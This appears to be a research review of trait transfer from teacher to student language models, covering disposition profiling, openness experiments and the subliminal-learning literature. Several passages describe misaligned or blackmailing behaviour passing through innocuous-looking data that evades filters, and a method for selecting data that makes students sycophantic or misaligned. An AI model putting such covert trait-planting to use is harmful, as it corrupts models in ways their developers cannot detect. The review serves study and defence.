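Newer studies disagree on whether closed tests make a model's values look weaker. *GYROval* (2026) reviews several conflicting results. In one study, models' choices looked nearly random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects were stronger without fixed options, and a third found models fairly consistent across formats. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) compared direct political questions with role-play scenarios that build up over several turns. Out of 10 values,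 models expressed about 0.75 more of them strongly at the scenarios' peak than under direct questions. This suggests that direct questions can understate a disposition, but the scenarios also press the model to make a decision, which could itself strengthen the views it expresses.

Llama 3's lean changed direction between closed tests and free text. For that model at least, the two formats seem to measure different things, and the closed tests did more than understate the lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, found that wording and language could also move a model's measured position. For building a corpus, the free text matters more because the student model will be trained on it.

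Open tests have their own problems. IssueBench tests models' political stance by asking for essays and similar texts, and *Templated or fully Synthetic?* extends it to requests for information and opinions. Three judge models scored each answer from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. The figures here are for prompts that a language model wrote. GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.98 when asked to write in favor of urgent climate action and +1.00 when asked to write for the other side. Much of this gap comes from the model following instructions. But when users revealed a view while asking for information or an opinion, the model moved 0.78 to 0.92 points toward those who favored immigration and stayed close to neutral with those who wanted to restrict it.

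GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.07 points from the center with neutral prompts and 0.48 points with the more leading templated prompts. This is some evidence that open prompts don't always bring out a model's values. A corpus of neutrally worded essay requests might contain little of this model's political lean, even if many different essays would satisfy each request. However, the result covers only explicit positions on six contested topics, and later training may have taught the model to be careful about those topics in particular.

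### Whether free output shows a disposition

One objection is that free output shows what was in the training corpus, not how the model tends to behave. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the full training data of three base models for exact matches to the models' outputs. With no prompt, 41% of the outputs from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. Most of the matches they inspected were coding exercises or other code. With everyday sentences as prompts, the rate was below 1% for every model.

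So the objection is partly right for base models without a prompt. It is unclear how far the objection applies to Kwon and Zou's results, because their models had been through later training and Barmina and colleagues didn't test any models that had. Kwon and Zou themselves suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from exam data in its training.

The habits still matter, because dispositions often come from the training data. A preference for stern schoolteachers that persists across changes of wording and task still counts as a disposition, but reciting a memorized software license does not.

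Sampling settings are a similar worry, because a higher temperature makes rare continuations more common. *Artificial Hivemind* raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p, a rule that drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so the repetition doesn't depend on one setting. When two teachers use the same settings, the settings alone can't explain a difference between them, although they can make it larger or smaller.

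The style of the seeds also affects the topics a model writes about. Kwon and Zou split their seeds into random halves, each with the same mix of styles, and both halves produced nearly the same topics. Changing the style had a larger effect. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more text about medicine and biology.

### A profiling protocol

No standard protocol exists, but these studies suggest a reasonable one.

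The test should use about 200 prompts from the pool that will produce the corpus, covering every type it contains, such as stories, advice and opinions. The prompts should be neutral, and some should have a second wording. The test can also include a few dozen seeds without a topic to look for surprises. The chat template, hidden instructions and sampling settings should match those of the real run, because *The AI Fiction Paradox* reports that a single model's fiction can vary markedly with the means of access, the prompting and the workflow.

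**Samples per prompt.** Ten answers to each of 200 prompts give 2,000 per teacher, enough for a habit found in 2% of answers to appear about 40 times. Adding prompts is better than adding answers per prompt, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Suppose a habit appears in about half of all answers, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. If the two teachers get separate sets of prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their rates is about 5 percentage points with 200 prompts and ten answers to each, but about 14 points with 20 prompts and 100 answers to each. Giving both teachers the same prompts will usually reduce both margins.

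Adding two or three models from other families to the comparison, besides the neutral teacher, shows whether a new teacher would avoid the habit. Human text, preferably from before chatbots were common, helps separate the habits of AI models from ordinary conventions of writing.

The judges who score the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three judge models score each short political answer this way and took the median. A developer who also wants a quick closed test can check its results against free text on the same items, as *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) does with politicians' social media posts.

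Testing 304 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms even if two teachers were identical. It is safer to look for differences on half of the prompts and count only those that reappear on the other half, in the same direction and with a second judge. A difference between teachers should also be larger than the difference between two sets of texts from the same teacher. In Kwon and Zou's figures, the topics of GPT-OSS texts differed by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1 between random halves of the seeds, but by only 0.06 between the two sizes of GPT-OSS.

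Finally, the developer has to decide how large a difference is worth acting on. In a corpus of 100,000 stories, a gap of 5 percentage points means 5,000 more stories with the habit. Those extra stories may be harmless if the habit is writing about rivers, but they may be too many if it is praising obedience.

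## Testing whether open prompts pass on more of a trait

Testing whether a student picks up more of a trait from open prompts requires training students on open and narrow prompts and comparing them. In *Phantom Transfer*, with one target preference and one student model, the student named the target in over 50% of answers after training with highly open prompts, against under 20% with moderately open ones. The paper conjectures that open prompts give the teacher more room to express the preference.

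The gap is large and in the direction the openness hypothesis predicts. But it comes from one preference and one student, and it compares high openness with moderate openness, so it doesn't cover prompts with a single right answer. It also doesn't show whether the open answers contained more of the preference or the student learned more from each trace of it.

### A fair experiment

A fondness for owls would be a good trait to test because it is harmless and easy to detect, and most models don't already have it.

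One judge model would rank a large pool of prompts by openness, and the researchers would keep the top, middle and bottom fifths. Two teachers, one that prefers owls and one neutral, would answer every selected prompt with the same sampling settings. The right neutral teacher depends on how the other one got its trait. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used teachers that preferred particular animals. When the preference came from a system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message), the control had a system prompt that only called it a helpful assistant. When the preference came from fine-tuning, the control went through the same kind of fine-tuning without the preference.

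Two teachers and three levels of openness make six datasets. Training a student from each of three model families on every dataset, with five random seeds each, would take 90 runs. The seeds change details such as the order of the examples. The researchers would then ask each student questions unlike those in the training data, such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Let T be the percentage of owl answers from students of the owl-loving teacher, and N the percentage from students of the neutral teacher. Uptake at each level of openness is U = T − N, and the effect of openness is U_open − U_narrow. Here is an invented example:

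| Training prompts | Owl-loving teacher's students (T) | Neutral teacher's students (N) | Uptake (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30% | 9% | 21 points |
| Narrow | 8% | 4% | 4 points |

The effect of openness is 17 points. If the untrained model names owls 3% of the time, comparing with that model alone would give uptakes of 27 and 5 points and an effect of 22. That would be too high, because training on the neutral teacher's open answers raised the rate by 6 points even though that teacher doesn't have the trait.

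The number of seeds strongly affects how precisely the experiment can measure the effect of openness. Suppose results for the same student and dataset vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points. The effect of openness combines four averages, so with five seeds its standard error is 2 × 6/√5, or about 5.4 points. An effect of 17 points would then be fairly clear for one student model. With a single seed, the standard error would be 12 points, and a 17-point effect could easily be due to chance.

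Leaving out the owl-loving teacher's answers can give a different result from replacing them with a neutral teacher's answers to the same prompts. Google DeepMind found small sets of prompts where switching the teacher removed a Gemini model's confusion about dates and its tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, but dropping the prompts did not. One possible reason is that the student learns something from the new teacher's answers. Uptake in this design therefore means the difference between training on the owl-loving teacher's answers and training on the neutral teacher's, which may be larger than the difference between training on the owl-loving teacher's answers and leaving those prompts out.

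### Length, share, topic and drift

**Answer length.** If 5,000 stories average 400 tokens and 5,000 temperature conversions average 5, one student trains on 2 million tokens and the other on 25,000. The student trained on stories might pick up more of the trait only because it saw 80 times as much text. Matching the token counts by adding conversions would take a total of 400,000 conversions, and the student trained on them would then see 80 times as many examples as the other.

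A better design would use only prompts whose answers run to about 100 tokens at every level of openness. The narrow prompts would then ask for translations, summaries and worked explanations instead of just a temperature. Truncating long stories would be a poor alternative, since a story's moral often comes at the end. But with lengths matched this way, the experiment would mostly test freedom of content, and it couldn't show what happens when a prompt leaves almost no freedom of any kind.

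Filtering can leave the open and narrow datasets with different shares of answers from the teacher with the trait. A filter for mentions of owls will probably remove more stories than translations. Suppose it removes 40% of the stories and 2% of the translations, and the researchers replace them with neutral answers. The owl-loving teacher would then have written 60% of the open dataset and 98% of the narrow one, which could hide a real effect of openness. The researchers can avoid this by replacing the removed answers with new ones from the same teacher that also pass the filter, and by having the neutral teacher answer the same final list of prompts.

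Diluting the data can weaken a trait's expression faster than it reduces the teacher's share. In the earlier example, an owl appeared in 20% of one teacher's stories and 2% of the other's, a divergence of 0.30 nats per story. If the neutral teacher writes half of the first set, owls appear in 11% of it. The divergence is then 0.11 ln(0.11/0.02) + 0.89 ln(0.89/0.98), or about 0.10 nats, a third of the original.

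In the main test, though, the researchers should not force the two datasets to mention owls equally often. If open prompts produce more mentions of owls, that is part of the effect they want to measure.

**Topic.** Researchers can write prompts in matched sets to keep the subject the same at every level of openness. In a set about a forest at night, the narrow prompt could ask for a translation of a paragraph about the forest, the middle one for a description that includes five given facts, and the open one for a story set there. However, specifying the setting makes the open prompt less open. A separate group of prompts with no topic, such as "Tell me a story", would show how much difference this makes.

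Whether a trait passes to a student may depend on the topic of the prompts. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a company study of financial reasoning, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, but students trained on its answers showed no similar censorship. Finance questions probably give a teacher few chances to censor anything about Chinese politics, so the trait may never have entered the data. The result is reassuring for anyone building a similar finance model, but it would be weak evidence about a corpus of political essays.

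**Drift.** Fine-tuning on almost any data can change how a model answers a question about its favorite animal. The neutral teacher's students show the average size of this drift, but two neutral datasets can also differ by chance. Kim and Choi found that text from teachers with different neutral prompts differed in 8 to 40 features, such as how often a character appeared in a certain position. They used the disagreement between neutral teachers to set a noise threshold and ignored smaller differences. The openness experiment could do the same by training some students on a second neutral teacher's answers and measuring how much the two neutral groups differ.

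### Testing many traits against each other

When a study reports only one trait, readers can't easily tell whether a student has learned to like owls in particular or has changed more generally. The researchers could also easily have tried ten traits and published only the one that transferred. A confusion matrix helps with both problems. Researchers train one student for each trait and test every student for every trait. Each row of the matrix is a student, each column is a test, and each cell is the change from the untrained model.

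In this invented matrix, the four teachers are fond of owls, tea, trains and violins. The tests are questions about a favorite animal, drink, way to travel and instrument. The numbers are changes in percentage points.

| Teacher's preference | Owl test | Tea test | Train test | Violin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | **24** | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Tea | 7 | **12** | 8 | 2 |
| Trains | 6 | 1 | **10** | 0 |
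| Violins | 8 | 3 | 10 | **3** |
| None (neutral) | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The train-loving teacher's student became 10 points more likely to name trains. Nearly all of that change is drift, because the neutral teacher's student rose by 9 points, as did the students of the other three trait-bearing teachers on average. The owl result is much stronger, because the owl-loving teacher's student rose by 24 points and the other three by an average of 7, a difference of 17 points. The same difference is 10 points for tea and 2 for violins.

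A simple statistical model covers the whole matrix except the neutral row:

y_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + γd_ij + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the result when student i takes test j, and μ is the overall level. The row effect r_i allows for a student that scores high on everything, and the column effect c_j allows for a test on which every student's score rises. The term d_ij is 1 on the diagonal, where the test matches the teacher's trait, and 0 elsewhere, while ε_ij is noise. The goal is to estimate γ, the extra change on the diagonal. In a complete matrix, the estimate is the diagonal average minus the average of the other cells, which here is 12.25 − 4.75 = 7.5 points.

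Reporting only the 24-point rise for owls would overstate the transfer. The average across all four traits is less than a third of that, and two of the traits barely transferred.

There are 24 ways to match the four students with the four tests, and the correct one gives the highest diagonal total. If the labels were unrelated to the scores, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With eight traits there would be 40,320 ways, so a larger matrix can give much stronger evidence.

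The researchers need to fix the list of traits before they see the results. They can first check that each test works by giving the student the trait directly, perhaps with a system prompt saying that it loves violins. If the student's answers hardly change, the violin test can't detect much, and it's fair to drop it before the experiment starts. Dropping violins after seeing the 3 in the table would be selective reporting.

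To test whether open prompts pass on more of a trait, the researchers would build one matrix from open prompts and another from narrow ones, then compare the two values of γ. A full matrix with 24 traits needs 24 training runs but 576 tests. If that is too many tests, they could test each student on its own trait and five others, which leaves 144. The students' tests have to overlap enough to separate the row and column effects from γ.

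The choice of scale can also change whether open or narrow prompts appear to pass on more of a trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures how eliciting one trait in a model changes another, using a judge's scores from 0 to 100. It converts each score s to ln[(s + 0.5)/(100.5 − s)], averages over the test prompts, and divides by a standard deviation to make different traits comparable. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 5 counts more than eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. Suppose the trait raises a student's score from 30 to 45 after open prompts and from 2 to 10 after narrow ones. Open prompts then have the larger effect in points (15 against 8) but the smaller one on the converted scale (0.6 against 1.5, before dividing by the standard deviation). Neither scale is wrong, so researchers should choose one before running the test.

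A confusion matrix can understate transfer if the traits are related. If a student that learns to love owls also becomes fonder of violins, the model treats part of a real effect as background. Choosing traits that seem unrelated may not prevent this. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment that trained a model to have more of each of 24 traits, and separately less of each, then tested for all 24. Outside groups submitted forecasts before the data were public. The best forecast had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if its blank cells counted as predictions of no change. The highest possible score was about 0.85. Since people can't yet predict these side effects well, a neutral row is worth having even in a large matrix.

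### Dilemmas with and without a required choice

Motivated reasoning means looking for reasons to justify a choice one already favors. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested whether a student model can learn this from a teacher's answers. One teacher was the original Qwen3.5-9B. The other was a variant that had been trained to favor gambles and sometimes rationalized its choices.

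Each teacher answered three sets of prompts. In the first, every prompt was a dilemma between a gamble and a guaranteed option, and the teacher could choose either. In the second, a rule required the guaranteed option. The third set was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the same rule. Koghuashvili fine-tuned six Qwen3.5-9B students, one for each combination of teacher and dataset, on the teacher's reasoning and final answers.

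Students of the gamble-loving teacher could learn to rationalize breaking a rule even when every dilemma in the training data allowed either choice, so the data contained no violations. Koghuashvili also confirmed that motivated reasoning transfers to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model, so the effect doesn't depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

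The first dataset is particularly relevant to openness because both options were allowed, which gave the teacher a free choice. A developer who checked its answers for broken rules would find none, even when it chose the gamble. But its reasoning could still show how it argues for the option it prefers. The student may have learned a general habit of favoring gambles and finding reasons for them, then applied it when a rule required the other option.

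More freedom doesn't necessarily lead to more transfer. A rule reduces the number of acceptable answers, but a teacher that breaks the rule can express its disposition very clearly. As an invented example, suppose the gamble-loving teacher gambles 80% of the time when either choice is allowed, and the original model 40%. The divergence between their choices is 0.33 nats. If a rule against gambling cuts these rates to 30% and 2%, the divergence rises to 0.58 nats, even though only one answer is now acceptable. A narrower prompt could therefore reveal more of a trait if the trait includes a willingness to break rules.

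The three datasets also differ in ways other than openness. The mixed dataset has a much smaller share of dilemmas than the other two, so weaker transfer from it could be due to dilution. In all three, the teacher writes its reasoning in its own words, as in Tang and Yen's experiment. Each combination has only one Qwen student, so differences in results between the datasets could also be due to the random seed.

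A more direct test of freedom of choice would use the same dilemmas with and without the rule, keep the share of dilemmas constant, and repeat each run with several seeds. It could also train some students on the final choices alone. If motivated reasoning transferred only to students trained on the reasoning, transfer would depend on the freedom to argue for a choice, and the number of permitted choices might matter very little.

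### Greater expression or greater uptake

There is good evidence that transfer doesn't simply scale with how much two teachers' texts differ, so open prompts that double the difference won't necessarily double how much of the trait a student takes up. Kim and Choi had teachers that loved ravens or snails write lists of numbers, which can carry a preference to a student without naming an animal. When Kim and Choi banned a wide range of characters, the two teachers' lists were still 81% as different in their character frequencies as before, but the measured transfer to students fell to a quarter of its previous level. Making the average size of the numbers equal, by contrast, left transfer unchanged. Only some of the differences between the teachers' texts seem to have affected transfer.

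The training method can also affect how strongly a student picks up a trait, even when the data stays the same. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a bias toward owls, cats or dogs. One adjusts all of the student's parameters, and the other, LoRA, trains a much smaller set of added parameters. The LoRA students picked up the owl and cat biases more strongly than the other students did, and the dog bias about equally. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a poor setting is unlikely to explain the difference, but they used only one seed.

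Both results come from number lists and may not hold for stories. Still, they suggest that a large divergence under open prompts isn't enough to predict large uptake. They also suggest that an openness experiment should use the same training method throughout, or test several methods at every level of openness.

The researchers could add a second stage to the main experiment to separate expression from uptake. They would replace some of the owl-loving teacher's stories with neutral ones until the divergence per example matched that of the narrow dataset, then train new students. If the open prompts no longer passed on more of the trait, greater expression would probably explain most of their original advantage. If they still did, students would seem to learn more from open text even when it contains no more of the trait. They might, for instance, generalize more readily from a character's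 choices in a story than from the wording of a translation.

The second stage would not fully settle the question, because two datasets can have the same divergence and still differ in how much a student can learn from them, as Kim and Choi's experiment shows. Repeating the test with another measure, such as the number of visible references to owls, would make the answer more convincing.

The result in *Phantom Transfer* is reasonable evidence that open prompts can pass on more of a preference from teacher to student. A plausible explanation is that the teacher expresses the preference more when the prompts are open. Koghuashvili's results show that a trait can transfer when the teacher has a free choice, but not that the freedom increases the transfer. None of these experiments shows that a student learns more from open text than from narrow text when both express a trait equally.

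## Why narrowly constrained data can still carry traits

A student model can pick up its teacher's favorite animal by training on thousands of lists of three-digit numbers, which have no plot, tone or opinions. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. The effect is the strongest evidence against the idea that traits pass mainly through open-ended prompts.

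### Owls and misalignment in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave a copy of a model a love of owls, through either fine-tuning or a system prompt, and used it as a teacher. The teacher continued number sequences with completions such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every completion that broke a strict format and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than the original model did. It also named them more often than a control student trained on the original model's numbers, so training on number lists alone doesn't explain the change. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, reports a 60% success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano.

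Students also picked up more worrying traits. When a teacher was misaligned, giving harmful answers its developers would not want, training on its numbers made the student misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They repeated the test with step-by-step solutions to math problems, keeping only those that were correct and looked harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Traits also passed to students through computer code.

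Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hidden references to the trait. They used classifiers built from language models, showed a model examples of the data, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the trait.

The trait also did not transfer to most other models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer between different GPT models was unreliable, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same checkpoint. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, a capable model from another family might have learned it too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 *Nature* version, slightly broadens the condition for transfer to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

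### The effect of a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this dependence. A simplified version uses squared loss and a single training step.

Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is small. Let f(θ) be the list of the model's outputs on the training prompts, and let J be the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately f(θ) + Jd.

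The student's loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the starting point, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJd, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = ηJᵀJd

The inner product of this step with d measures whether the student moves toward the teacher:

d · Δθ = ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

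Suppose a toy model has two weights, and its preference for owls depends only on the first. The teacher's first weight is 0.1 higher than the student's and its second is the same, so d = (0.1, 0). The model's number output depends on both weights, with sensitivity J = (2, 1), so the teacher's number output is higher by Jd = 0.2. If the student takes one step toward that output with η = 0.1, its weights change by 0.1 × 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.04, 0.02). Although the student trained only on numbers, its first weight has moved 40% of the way to the teacher's.

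In a model from another family, the first weight might instead affect a fondness for violins, so there would be no reason to expect that matching the same numbers would make the student like owls. The two models also differ in so many other ways that d is not small, and the calculation no longer holds.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. If the teacher had raised both weights by 0.1 but its numbers depended only on the second, the student would move toward the teacher without becoming fonder of owls. Real training also takes many steps and usually uses sampled text instead of exact outputs. Cloud and colleagues still found the effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits without training on images of digits or the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

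### Freedom in tokens when the meaning is fixed

If d changes no output probability on a prompt, then Jd = 0, and imitating the teacher on that prompt passes on nothing. The temperature prompt, which both teachers answer with "59 °F", is an example. This point about openness is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

If the probabilities do differ, the difference need not mean anything to a reader. For the log loss used in SFT and a small d, the inner product, averaged over the answers the teacher might write, is about 2η times the KL divergence between the teacher's answers and the starting model's. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proves a related result about a "preference gap", which is the log-probability of an answer under the trait-inducing prompt minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. The average of this gap over the biased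 teacher's answers equals the average KL divergence between the biased teacher and the neutral ones.

A request for ten random numbers leaves a lot of room for such differences. With 10^30 equally likely lists, the divergence could in principle reach 69 nats, although a love of owls would produce only a tiny fraction of that. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a trait can be transmitted without freedom of meaning, though it may still need freedom in the choice of tokens. Even if every acceptable answer to a prompt has the same meaning, a developer can't assume the prompt is safe.

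There is some evidence that restricting the teacher's choice of tokens reduces the transfer of traits. When Zur and colleagues allowed only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for transferring a preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its single most likely token. Without randomness, the prompt still allowed many answers, and the teacher that preferred cats could consistently choose different ones from a neutral teacher.

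### Teachers and students from different families

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of their starting point two models must share for a trait to pass from one to the other. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, with variants that differ in their initial weights, training text or the order of that text. They ran many combinations of training settings and counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student.

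| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
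| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is much stronger when the models share a starting point, but this isn't necessary. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 229 such students only 5% of the time. The size of the cross-family effect is less certain. The strongest Pythia results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and most of the models had only 160 million parameters.

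Models also differ in how well they pass on preferences and how well they acquire them. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers at different stages of Pythia's pretraining. One checkpoint was an effective teacher but learned little as a student. A formula that multiplied a teacher score by a student score, and adjusted for how close the two checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in the Pythia experiments. A model that barely learns from its own numbers may therefore still pass a preference to another model, so it's safer for developers to test the exact pair they plan to use.

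Training on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, made cross-model transfer more common. In one version, the student wrote the text, the teacher supplied the probabilities, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The student can learn that the teacher gives "bear" an unusually high probability even if no bear appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the cross-model effect may therefore come from a visible preference in the probabilities. Conmy's experiments with Gemma teachers showed that ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families, but a reader or filter then has some chance of finding the cause in the text.

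### Five explanations of the hidden signal

The theorem explains why the student moves toward the teacher, but not which tokens matter or what changes inside the student. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations.

| Explanation | Claim | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, and vice versa | Those numbers alone make owls more likely |
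| Divergence tokens | The signal sits where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens | Excluding those positions stops the transfer |
| Steering-vector distillation | The student learns a nearly constant shift in its internal state | Removing the shift removes the trait |
| Trait-direction drift | Many weak pushes add up over training | Data with larger preference gaps causes more drift |
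| Log-linearity | Examples weakly related to a trait can add up to its effect | Existing examples can instill a trait if chosen well |

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal state has only thousands of dimensions, so the model can't adjust every token's probability independently. Raising one token's probability can also raise the probability of others, an effect called **token entanglement**. Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls and asked for its favorite animal. Of all the numbers it could have answered with, 087 had the highest probability. They then told an unmodified copy that it loved the number 087, and "owl" rose from 1% probability to one of the five most likely answers. Telling the model that it loved 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%.

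For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the data from the teacher that loved that animal. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests this more directly. A model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a row of numbers for that token. The researchers replaced the preferred token's row in a trained student with substitutes that overlapped to varying degrees with the rows of related tokens. With no overlap, the preference didn't leak through at all. More overlap generally raised the preferred token's score, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 27 rows.

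This is good evidence that entanglement can carry a preference, but subliminal learning doesn't seem to require it. Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning after excluding entangled tokens from training, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

Schrodi and colleagues looked instead for divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. After the same few numbers, for example, an owl-loving teacher might predict 384 and a cat-loving one 391. According to Nief and colleagues, masking these positions during training eliminates the transfer. Tang and Yen found something similar with science and math questions, but excluding the divergent positions only weakened the transfer.

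The order of the numbers also seems to matter in some models. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers keeps their overall frequencies but destroys their order. Tang and colleagues report that in earlier tests on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, this shuffling sharply reduced transfer. In their own test, they recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists, which preserved only these frequencies, kept 40–92% of the preference transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

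**Steering vectors.** A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues computed one by averaging the difference between the teacher's internal state with a cat-loving system prompt and with a neutral one. The vector pointed in a similar direction to the average change that training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers caused in the student. Training on a neutral teacher's numbers caused a change that aligned little with the vector.

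Blank and colleagues then intervened on both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the teacher kept its system prompt. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt produced numbers that carried the trait. In the trained student, reversing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference.

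The account also predicts, though imperfectly, which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for the animals whose vectors worked best for steering also tended to transfer best (a rank correlation of 0.75). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect did not transfer. The peacock vector steered well, but the preference for peacocks transferred only after longer training. Tang and colleagues also found that, in Pythia, steering did not detectably improve predictions once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

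Newer results are broadly consistent with a shared direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) used students trained on numbers to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the preferred animal more often, and a constant part of the student's change explained much of the shift in the image representations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer rose 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama, which suggests that arbitrary features of the weights help carry traits.

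A single answer barely changes the student, so the signal is easy to miss. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* correlates each answer's preference gap with its effect on the student. For one training step, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.27. They rose to between 0.77 and 0.85 when the researchers grouped answers by the size of the gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. Averaging over many answers in each group probably explains some of that increase.

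When the researchers also penalized students for drifting too far in the measured direction, malicious answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. This makes it more likely that the drift helps cause the behavior. However, large gaps predicted behavior much less well in Llama than in Qwen.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) proposes a more general mechanism. It relies on an approximation called log-linearity, in which the log-probability of an answer is an inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the question and answer. The vector for a question and answer about budgeting might then point slightly in the same direction as the vector for a system prompt about owls, and training on many such answers could shift a model as that prompt would. MIT lecture notes on this account describe subliminal effects as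 bringing out tendencies that the model already had.

The mechanism suggests a way to choose data without having a biased teacher write any. Take a question x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and let s be a system prompt that induces the trait. The score is

w = [ln p(y⁺ | x, s) − ln p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)]

If the system prompt raises the preferred answer's lead from 0.5 nats to 0.8, the pair's score is 0.3. Researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student to favor the preferred answer in each. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way from an existing dataset made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than random pairs did.

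Unlike the effects in the owl experiments, these effects cross between models. The selected answers are ordinary text, so they may contain weak clues that many models interpret similarly. These effects also show that whoever selects the data can introduce a trait, even if the writer doesn't have it.

These explanations overlap. The one based on divergence tokens describes where the signal is, while those based on steering vectors and drift describe what the student learns from it. Entanglement could explain why a teacher's preference for an animal changes the numbers it generates. None of them yet explains all the differences between models.

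### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA changes a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + (α/r)BA, where α scales the change and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have.

With 10,000 number lists per dataset, Nief and colleagues found that transfer to Qwen2.5-7B rose with rank and then fell. The cat trait transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64, while the dolphin trait never transferred. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, produced no transfer. Blank and colleagues likewise found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in three models. They also reported that subliminal learning needed an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, which scales the size of each weight's updates separately.

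The effect also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers at rank 8, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. In other students, applying the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect.

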